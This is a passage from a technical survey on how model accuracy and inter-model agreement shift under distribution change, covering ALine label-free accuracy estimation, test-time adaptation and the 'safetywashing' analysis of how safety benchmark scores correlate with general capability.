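The noise experiment is good support for the covariance part of the theory. The rest of the theory matches real networks less closely. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line in the team's simulation. The theoretical line always passes through 50% on both axes, while lines fitted to real models need an offset as well as a slope. Nobody can measure α, γ or Δ for a new set of photographs in advance, so the theory cannot yet predict which natural shifts will show a trend.

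### Models that make the same mistakes

Another approach starts from the models' mistakes and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. An early example is *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which treats each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. If the new set has a larger share of hard images, and accuracy on hard images rises linearly with accuracy on easy ones, then accuracy on the new set also rises linearly with accuracy on the original. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

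*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives a more general argument. If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do, the test images fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong.

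The two middle groups determine whether the models lie on a line under a shift. If all three models are right on 50% of the shifted images and each middle group grows to 12%, the accuracies become 50%, 62% and 74%, evenly spaced as before. If one middle group grows to 40% and the other disappears, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line. A linear trend therefore requires that the models succeed on nested sets of images and that the shift changes the middle groups in roughly equal proportion.

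Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. For every pair of models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and for 76% of pairs on less than 5%. If models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 12%. The shift was also mild in the required sense. Mania and Sra took the models three at a time and measured the share of images that produced each combination of right and wrong answers. For 95% of the combinations, the share on ImageNetV2 was at most half a percentage point below the share on the original test set and at most half a point above 1.25 times that share.

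Under these limits, if a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong on at most 5% of images, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must lie within 2.3 points of a common line. The bound rises to 4.2 points if the limits must cover every combination instead of 95% of them. The real models lie within one point of the probit line, so the argument explains why they are roughly aligned but not why the trend is so exact. It also gives no reason to prefer the probit scale, since two joined straight segments fit these models almost as well.

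This account helps explain which networks depart from the trend. A network can have effective robustness if the images it gets right differ from those other models get right, and Mania and Sra guess that this is why CLIP has it. Andreassen and colleagues later found that pretrained networks make different mistakes from standard ones, which supports the guess. It remains unexplained why standard networks make such similar mistakes. The cause could be their shared training data, their designs or something else.

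### When better models do worse

The line can also slope downwards when models gain accuracy on the original test set by using a pattern that causes errors under the shift. In a large study of fine-tuned ImageNet networks, Wenzel and colleagues found rising, vertical and flat trends, as well as shapeless clouds, but no falling trend.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies missed negative correlations because of the models they chose. They took ten networks that Camelyon17's creators had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the final layer for one to ten epochs, using ten new seeds per network, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

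The differences were small, so the team also trained final layers in groups of 24 with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell. When the team plotted only classifiers trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

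The team trained networks by standard methods on five further datasets and recorded every epoch. Four of the five showed inverse correlations to some extent. One of the four was Waterbirds, which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the kind of bird in training but often does not in testing. Another covered research papers over time, so the effect is not limited to images.

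Teney and colleagues also prove that the trade-off can arise in linear regression. Adding a spurious feature, which is related to the answer only in the training distribution, lowers the error there but raises it under a large enough shift. They expect accuracy on shifted data to rise with accuracy on the original data under mild shifts and to fall under larger ones, and they give ImageNet and ImageNetV2 as their example of the mildest shift. Their evidence is therefore no reason to doubt the linear trend on ImageNetV2.

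Studies usually keep only the models with the highest ordinary accuracy, which can discard the best model under a shift if its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower. The main comparison in DomainBed selected networks this way, which hid IRM's success on Colored MNIST. But the specialised losses gained little on average even with oracle selection, so biased selection does not explain the weak results elsewhere.

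Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data together with nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct label, can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to rely on some irrelevant detail that distinguishes it from other examples. This does little harm until a shift changes such details and causes errors. In one of the paper's simulations, adding training data always raised ordinary accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered accuracy under the shift.

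Noisy labels break the linear trend only if the shift also changes the details that models used to fit the wrong labels. Many of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and its training labels are probably no cleaner, yet accuracy on ImageNetV2 still rises with accuracy on ImageNet. The shift to ImageNetV2 apparently changes those details very little.

### Whether a benchmark with a line can test robustness

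A more basic objection to benchmarks such as ImageNetV2 is that they may not test what their makers intended. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of most benchmarks for generalisation under shift. They reason that models that exploit harmful spurious correlations should do well on the original data and badly under the shift, so a strong rising trend suggests that the benchmark does not contain the harmful kind of shift.

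According to an earlier paper on the same idea, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is useful only if the misleading correlation reverses under the shift, or at least becomes much less informative compared with the noise. The following invented example compares a model that uses only an animal's shape with one that uses only the background.

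| Model | Original test set (%) | Background slightly less reliable (%) | Background reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uses background | 95 | 85 | 10 |

Under the mild shift, the model that uses the background loses ten points but is still the better of the two, so the danger of relying on backgrounds shows up only under the reversal. A benchmark with the mild shift would favor models that rely on backgrounds, and a training method that prevented this reliance would appear to fail.

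Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the rising trend disappears under those conditions. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show the trend. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

A rising trend over a whole test set can also hide a falling trend in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and the paper's abstract reports that they sometimes made up over half of the test set. A search like this will always turn up a few images by chance, but chance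 is unlikely to explain all of them because the subsets are large and their images share recognisable content.

If the objection is correct, robustness methods should do better on datasets where a correlation reverses. The evidence is mixed:

- Group DRO's gain of 41 points on the worst group in CelebA is the clearest support.
- *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA. Its method also uses a few unlabelled images from the test domain, and most of the older methods in the comparison did little better than ordinary training or even worse.
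- *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reasons that strong, simple shifts such as those in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds favour specialised methods, while the subtler shifts in DomainBed do not. In its own test on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM led ordinary training by three points with 500 training images but by only one point with 2,000.
- *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains only when an artificial correlation was extreme and then flipped, which pushed ordinary training below chance. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than a model that ignored the correlation would have done.

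Better benchmarks would therefore make some methods look better, but they would not turn most of the negative results into positive ones.

### What the objection changes about the ImageNet findings

Taori and colleagues' measurements are sound, but some of them support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. The ImageNetV2 photographs were collected from Flickr using ImageNet's original procedure, so objects probably appear against the same usual backgrounds in both datasets. A network that learned to ignore backgrounds would lose a helpful clue on both test sets, so a ρ of zero on ImageNetV2 isn't evidence that a method fails to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

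ObjectNet is harder to dismiss because it deliberately varies scenes and poses to limit such biases. Most interventions still stay close to the line there. Defenders of the objection could reply that ObjectNet weakens the usual correlations without reversing them. The ImageNet-R results fit their view well, since texture is a much less reliable clue there and methods that reduce reliance on it rise far above the trend.

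The objection applies most strongly to tests of IRM and group DRO, which were designed to handle unstable correlations. It applies less to the 2020 study, which included neither method. The question for methods such as AugMix and adversarial training was whether their gains carry over to new photographs in general, and ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are fair tests of that.

A benchmark with a rising trend can also represent the shift that someone faces. A company that classifies satellite images needs to know how its model will do on next year's pictures, whether or not any correlation reverses, and on the FMoW images ordinary training is hard to beat. It is still unknown how often real shifts are of the harmful kind, and Teney and colleagues say this is difficult to estimate. Such datasets were scarce in the 2025 audit, but that may reflect how researchers collect images more than how the world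 changes. For a new application, it is safer to plot the accuracy of standard models on labelled images from it, both for the whole set and for separate subgroups, before relying on ordinary accuracy to choose a model.

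## Estimating accuracy without labels from agreement between models

Checking how well standard models do on a new application takes labelled images, which are expensive when only an expert such as a pathologist can label them. Unlabelled images are usually easy to get, and Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that these images are often enough to recover the accuracy trend. This is because agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to fall under a shift in much the same way as their accuracy does.

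### Two lines that nearly coincide

The agreement of two models is the share of images to which they give the same label, whether or not that label is right:

agr(h, h′) = P( h(x) = h′(x) ).

Baek and colleagues measured agreement between many pairs of networks on the original and shifted test sets and plotted the results on probit axes. Agreement followed a tight line when accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, but followed no clear line when accuracy didn't.

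| Shifted test set | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
| FMoW, later satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
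| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

The accuracy and agreement lines are close but not identical. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the accuracy line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2 and the agreement line predicts 70.7%. Among the five sets with a tight trend, only CIFAR-10.2 has slopes that differ by more than chance would explain.

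It isn't obvious why the lines match, since two networks can also agree by making the same mistake, and Baek and colleagues don't explain it. Earlier work had found that two copies of one architecture, trained with different random seeds, agree on in-distribution images about as often as they are right. This isn't true of most pairs with different architectures, but those pairs also fall on the agreement line, as do pairs of checkpoints from a single training run.

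### The ALine procedures

They turned the observation into two estimators, ALine-S (simple) and ALine-D. Both begin in the same way:

1. Collect at least three networks trained for the same task, and measure the accuracy of each, acc₁, on labelled in-distribution images.
2. For every pair, compute the agreement on the in-distribution images, agr₁, and on the unlabelled shifted images, agr₂.
3. Convert all these values to the probit scale.
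4. Fit a line through the pairs by least squares: probit(agr₂) = a · probit(agr₁) + b.
5. Check how closely the pairs follow the line. If they scatter widely, accuracy probably does too, and the estimates are unreliable.

ALine-S then applies the fitted line to each network's ordinary accuracy:

probit(acc₂(h)) = a · probit(acc₁(h)) + b.

ALine-D also uses how much each network agrees with the others under the shift. For every pair it sets up the equation

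½ [probit(acc₂(h)) + probit(acc₂(h′))] = probit(agr₂(h, h′)) + a · ( ½ [probit(acc₁(h)) + probit(acc₁(h′))] − probit(agr₁(h, h′)) ).

Every term on the right side of the equation is known. Three networks give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Larger collections give more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D solves them by least squares.

Here is an invented example. Networks A, B and C score 90%, 85% and 80% on the original test set.

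| Invented pair | Agreement, original images (%) | Agreement, shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88 | 77 |
| A and C | 84 | 73 |
| B and C | 82 | 70 |

The fitted line has slope 0.804 and intercept −0.201. For network A, probit(0.90) is 1.282, so ALine-S gives 0.804 × 1.282 − 0.201 = 0.829, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 79.6%.

| Invented network | Original accuracy (%) | ALine-S estimate (%) | ALine-D estimate (%) |
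|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| B | 85 | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| C | 80 | 68.3 | 68.6 |

ALine-D gives B a lower estimate because, under the shift, B agrees with both other networks slightly less than the line predicts.

A small collection is often enough. Baek and colleagues got good estimates with fewer than 15 networks on the three test sets they tried. Someone who has only one network can save checkpoints during its training and compare those. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

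### Comparison with other estimators

Most rival methods use a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label:

- **Average confidence** takes the mean confidence on the shifted images as the estimate of accuracy.
- **Difference of confidences (DOC)** subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the in-distribution accuracy.
- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** sets a threshold using labelled in-distribution images. If a network is 80% accurate, it picks the threshold that 80% of those images exceed. The share of shifted images above the same threshold is the estimate.
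- **Plain agreement** assumes that two networks are, on average, right as often as they agree.

The table gives each method's mean error in percentage points. The team used a variant of ATC based on the entropy of all the predicted probabilities and a variant of DOC that needs only one shifted dataset.

| Shifted test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
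| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 5.94 | 2.57 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1, new cell experiments | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 | 7.35 |
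| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 | 6.79 |

The estimation error of 66.2 for average confidence on ImageNetV2 is probably a mistake. For networks with around 70% accuracy there, the estimate would be only about 30 points too high even if they were always completely confident.

ALine-D has the lowest error on six of the eight sets other than ImageNetV2 and iWildCam, counting its near-tie with ATC on snow. Its lead over ATC is small on the sets with a tight trend, apart from RxRx1. ATC's estimates are worst for networks with low accuracy under the shift, while ALine-D's are about equally good whatever the network's accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the confidence methods, because the team ran each one with and without recalibrated confidence and reported the better result, a choice that requires labels.

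ALine's main advantage is the check in step 5, since the confidence methods offer no comparable warning. The check flags Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the two datasets where ALine-D has its largest errors.

### Models that do not show the effect

Older methods such as nearest neighbours follow the same accuracy line as neural networks but a different agreement line. On CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same older type follows a line whose slope and intercept differ from those of the accuracy line. ALine would therefore give wrong estimates for these models, even with a tight fit. Random-feature models came closest to neural networks, with similar slopes for agreement and accuracy on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

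A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training adjusts only the second. This makes it simple enough for exact mathematics. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analysed such models on a regression task with Gaussian data, where the shift changes the covariance of the inputs. They measured disagreement by the average squared difference between two models' outputs:

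Dis = E[ (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² ].

Whether disagreement follows a line depends on how the models differ and how they were trained:

- With more random features than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), disagreement follows an exact line as the number of features varies. This holds if the two models have different random first layers.
- With some regularisation, the line is only approximate.
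- With fewer features than training examples, there is no line.
- If the two models share their random first layer and differ only in their training examples, there is no line either.

When the exact line exists, it has the same slope as the line for prediction error, but the intercept can differ. An intercept 0.1 too high on the probit scale would inflate an accuracy estimate of about 70% by 3.5 points, and step 5 would not reveal the error. These results are for regression, so they do not prove that the same happens with image labels, but the small gap between the two intercepts on ImageNetV2 is an error of this kind.

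Lee and colleagues also found a more serious problem when they ran random-feature models on real images. On Camelyon17 and a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, disagreement followed a line while error showed no clear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which does not affect disagreement. For example, if pathologists at a new hospital applied a stricter definition of a tumour, the networks would give the same answers as before, so their agreement would stay the same while their accuracies changed. The deep networks that Baek and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 scattered in both agreement and accuracy, so the check worked there, but the theory does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

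### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks. Developers often fine-tune such a model only lightly, so several fine-tuned copies may give nearly the same answers. If they still agree on the shifted images, the agreement line lies close to the diagonal, and ALine predicts almost no loss of accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. In one experiment, the researchers trained many linear classifiers on CLIP's features of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted images. The errors below are percentages of the true accuracy, so a 10% error on an accuracy of 60% is six percentage points.

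| What differs between the copies | ALine-D error (%) |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the final layer | 14.6 |
| Order of the training images | 37.0 |
| Random 10% subset of the training images | 35.9 |

Only random starting weights reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. This was also true when the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, and for language models, though the choice mattered less there. The copies in this experiment are linear classifiers, so the effect isn't limited to deep networks trained end to end. Baek and colleagues had found that the two lines didn't match for linear models trained on raw pixels, which suggests that the features matter more than the classifier on top of them.

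With suitably varied copies, ALine did much better than confidence methods on some shifts. On product photographs from OfficeHome, for example, ALine-S had an error of 11.8%, compared with 63% to 84% for the confidence methods. On ImageNetV2, however, ATC had a lower error than ALine (3.0% compared with 8.4%). The comparison included only shifts where the R² for agreement was above 0.95, so the results apply only to shifts that pass a strict version of the check. Agreement did not give reliable estimates for different pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

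### Test-time adaptation

Another way to use unlabelled images is to adjust the network to them. Test-time adaptation does this while the network classifies the shifted images. One method recomputes the mean and variance in the network's batch normalisation layers from those images. Another, TENT, also tunes these layers to make the predictions more confident.

Researchers developed test-time adaptation to raise accuracy, but Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that it also restores missing linear trends between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. On Camelyon17, the adaptation method TENT raised the trend's R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

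| Shifted test set | Mean accuracy, before → after TENT (%) | ALine-D error, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 68.6 → 84.6 | 5.87 → 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 41.0 → 58.9 | 7.22 → 0.88 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 19.6 → 43.4 | 5.95 → 4.57 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.9 → 85.6 | 13.46 → 2.27 |
| iWildCam | 49.7 → 52.6 | 2.82 → 2.96 |

The gains are large on three of the five sets, small on corrupted ImageNet and absent on iWildCam. The starting error of 13.46 points on Camelyon17 is more than twice the 5.47 that Baek and colleagues reported for a different collection of networks. Without a trend, the size of the error evidently depends a lot on the choice of networks.

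The explanation comes from the Gaussian model by Miller and colleagues, in which a line appears if the shift only rescales the class means and covariances. Kim and colleagues compared the features that networks computed for clean CIFAR-10 images and for images with Gaussian noise. Before adaptation, the class means had a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means the same direction. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised this to 0.99, and raised the similarity of the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The shift was then close to a simple rescaling, but such a shift can still be large. On ImageNet with shot noise, accuracy remained about 40 points below ordinary accuracy even though the networks followed a tight line.

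A restored trend also helps researchers choose adaptation settings, such as the learning rate, without the labelled shifted images this normally requires. Kim and colleagues chose the settings with the highest ordinary accuracy. On Camelyon17, these settings scored on average 0.6 points below the best available. The gap was 9.7 points for learning rates on corrupted ImageNet, where networks adapted with very small learning rates did not follow the trend.

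Some kinds of adaptation do not restore the trend. With T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, R² for agreement on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 0.46. Results were also less consistent for networks without batch normalisation, which include most vision transformers. The estimates apply to the adapted networks, not the originals.

### A wider test and its failures

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest independent test, *ODP-Bench*, which covers ten label-free estimators, 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each estimator by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimator puts the models in the correct order of accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. They describe their agreement estimator as using agreement-on-the-line, but also discuss it in terms of the older theory of plain agreement, so it may not be exactly ALine.

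| Shifted test set | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 |
| FMoW | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.654 | −0.095 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of one patient group | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

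The rank correlation between agreement-based estimates and true accuracy exceeded 0.7, the team's threshold for an effective estimator, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than for any other method. But some high scores are easy to get. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly, and the benchmark does not include it as a baseline. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are, for example, five points too high.

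On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, choosing the model with the best score would usually mean choosing one of the worse ones. CelebA's test images show only blond men. Ordinary networks associate blond hair with women, so they tend to label these men dark-haired with high confidence. Networks that make the same mistake agree with one another, so agreement can be high when accuracy is low. Yu and colleagues also tested single categories of PACS, which are small groups too but lack a strong misleading correlation, and agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92. This suggests that the misleading correlation, rather than the small size of the group, causes the failure on CelebA.

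*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly criticizes agreement and confidence methods for getting all their evidence from models whose predictions the shift has already biased. It proposes adding evidence from a separate foundation model. This should help when the foundation model does not share the bias, but that is hard to establish without labels.

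Agreement is also a poor way to test whether a robustness intervention works. ALine-S places every network on the line, which assumes that its effective robustness is zero. ALine-D allows for differences between networks but could reverse them. A network that correctly classifies images the others get wrong will disagree with them, and ALine-D may lower its accuracy estimate as a result. Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks with high effective robustness make different mistakes from standard ones, so these networks are the most likely to be affected.

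For an ordinary network facing a shift like the one to ImageNetV2 or to later satellite images, an ALine estimate is usually within a few points of the true accuracy. It deserves little trust if the agreements scatter widely around the fitted line, if the networks are lightly fine-tuned copies with the same starting weights, or if the shift may have changed what the labels mean or broken a correlation that all the networks rely on. The last two problems can go unnoticed without labels, but labelling 200 randomly chosen images is enough to expose a large error, because it measures an accuracy of 70% to within about six points either way. A sample of that size would have revealed the failure on CelebA's blond men.

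## Separating safety gains from general capability

A language model can score higher on a safety test just because it has become more capable overall, as an image classifier can on new photographs. The higher score then doesn't show that a safety method worked. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem is. They define "safetywashing" as presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be used this way.

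### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

For ImageNet models, accuracy on the validation set measures ordinary ability. Language models have no single equivalent, so Ren and colleagues built one from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They tested 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which lack that training. They analysed the two groups separately:

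1. Put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of benchmark weights w, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted sums Bw vary as much as possible across the models.
4. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.
5. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer, and correlate the two sets of ranks (Spearman's correlation).

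If there were only two benchmarks and they were positively correlated, both weights would be about 0.707. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second would score 0.707 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.6 ≈ 1.13.

The chat models' scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If the 12 weights are roughly equal, a score of 4.85 corresponds to about 1.4 standard deviations above average on each benchmark. The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number captures most of the differences between models.

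Ranking the models makes the logit scale unnecessary, because stretching an axis does not change their order. But ranks do not show how much a safety score rises. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for harmful and power-seeking behaviour, scores barely differ between models. A reader's comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, the post that accompanied the paper, suggests also reporting the spread of scores, since nobody can advertise a big advance on a test where all models score about the same.

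### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, their 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Chat models (%) | Base models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8 | 90.5 |
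| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| ANLI | Text questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 | −31.6 |
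| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | Behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6 | −90.6 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse.

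A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Scores on tests of ethical knowledge correlate closely with capability, but scores for ethical behaviour in MACHIAVELLI do not. AdvGLUE alters questions from an ordinary language benchmark to mislead models, yet its scores have a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the same questions unaltered. The BBQ bias test has a second set of questions whose answers are clear from the text. Scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a measure of safety.

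WMDP's negative correlation with general capability is nearly automatic. The benchmark consists of factual questions and counts wrong answers as safe, so any model that knows less looks safer. Capability gains therefore can't be passed off as safety gains on WMDP, but a higher safety score could simply mean that the model got worse.

The results for calibration show how the choice of formula can decide the outcome. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. In a simplified form, it splits into two parts:

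Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))],

where c is the model's confidence and a(c) its accuracy at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. If one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better.

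Among chat models answering MMLU's exam questions, the Brier measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of its first part had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The separation is less clear on other question sets. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the square root of the first part had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy among chat models.

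### Judging benchmarks and judging models

Effective robustness and the capability correlation both deal with the same confounder, but effective robustness is used to evaluate models and the capability correlation is used to evaluate benchmarks. They can lead to opposite advice. ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost exactly, which makes ImageNetV2 a bad target for safety research by the standard of Ren and colleagues, but a useful test for Taori and colleagues, because even a small departure from such a tight trend is informative.

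The same subtraction works for a safety benchmark. In an invented example, suppose that ordinary models follow the line

safety score = 50 + 5 × capability score.

A developer's old model has a capability score of 1 and a safety score of 55. The new one scores 3 on capability and 66 on safety. The line predicts a safety score of 65 for the new model, so only one point of the 11-point gain needs a further explanation.

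Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep making such corrections. They write that early work on image corruptions proposed measures that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later work moved away from them. They therefore prefer benchmarks with the correction built in, like the calibration error above. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but not to discard an existing one if someone has already fitted a tight trend between its scores and accuracy.

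They acknowledge that a low correlation with general capability does not make a benchmark good either. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. They cite AugMix and the paper that introduced DeepAugment as examples of safety progress beyond general capability. But those methods' gains on corrupted images did not carry over to ImageNetV2, so showing that a gain is separate from capability is not enough to show that it matters.

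### Objections and replies

One objection is that users benefit from a more truthful model whether its truthfulness comes from a safety method or from scale. That is true, and it is the reason to report relative robustness alongside effective robustness. Ren and colleagues reply that such gains will come anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They add that greater capability brings greater risks, such as the weapons-related knowledge that WMDP measures, so better truthfulness scores do not show that overall risk has fallen.

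It is harder to tell whether the safety gains would come without safety training. Most chat models have had some, and larger models may learn more from it. The correlation would then be high because the training works, and removing it would remove the gain. The accompanying post describes this as the ideal, with training techniques tying as many safety properties as possible to capability. Comparing base models helps because they have not had this training. TruthfulQA's correlation is 69.7% even among base models, so safety training is probably not the main cause in that case.

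Correlations can also change with training. The post says that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. Ren and colleagues report that their results generally change little with base models, but in the table the correlation for human-written jailbreaks goes from −31.4% for chat models to −79.2% for base models, and the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions changes sign. One plausible reason for the jailbreak result is that weak base models give answers too poor to count as harmful, while strong ones comply competently. Training chat models to refuse would weaken that pattern.

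The sample is also small, and many of its models are related. Eight of the 26 chat models are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes, and five are Llama models. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval from roughly 0% to 70%, which makes it hard to distinguish "low" correlations from "high" ones. The models also range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations. Capability may explain much less of the difference between two leading models of similar strength. The main analysis leaves out closed models, and GPT-4o already scored well above the open ones in 2024.

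The image results depend heavily on which models are included. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between ImageNet accuracy and resistance to PGD attacks, and take this as evidence that the attack measures something other than capability. But 52 of the 64 networks they list come from four architectures, trained with many different perturbation limits. Training with a higher limit usually raises resistance and lowers ordinary accuracy, so a negative correlation is almost guaranteed. It is therefore weak evidence of how resistance changes when networks become more capable for other reasons.

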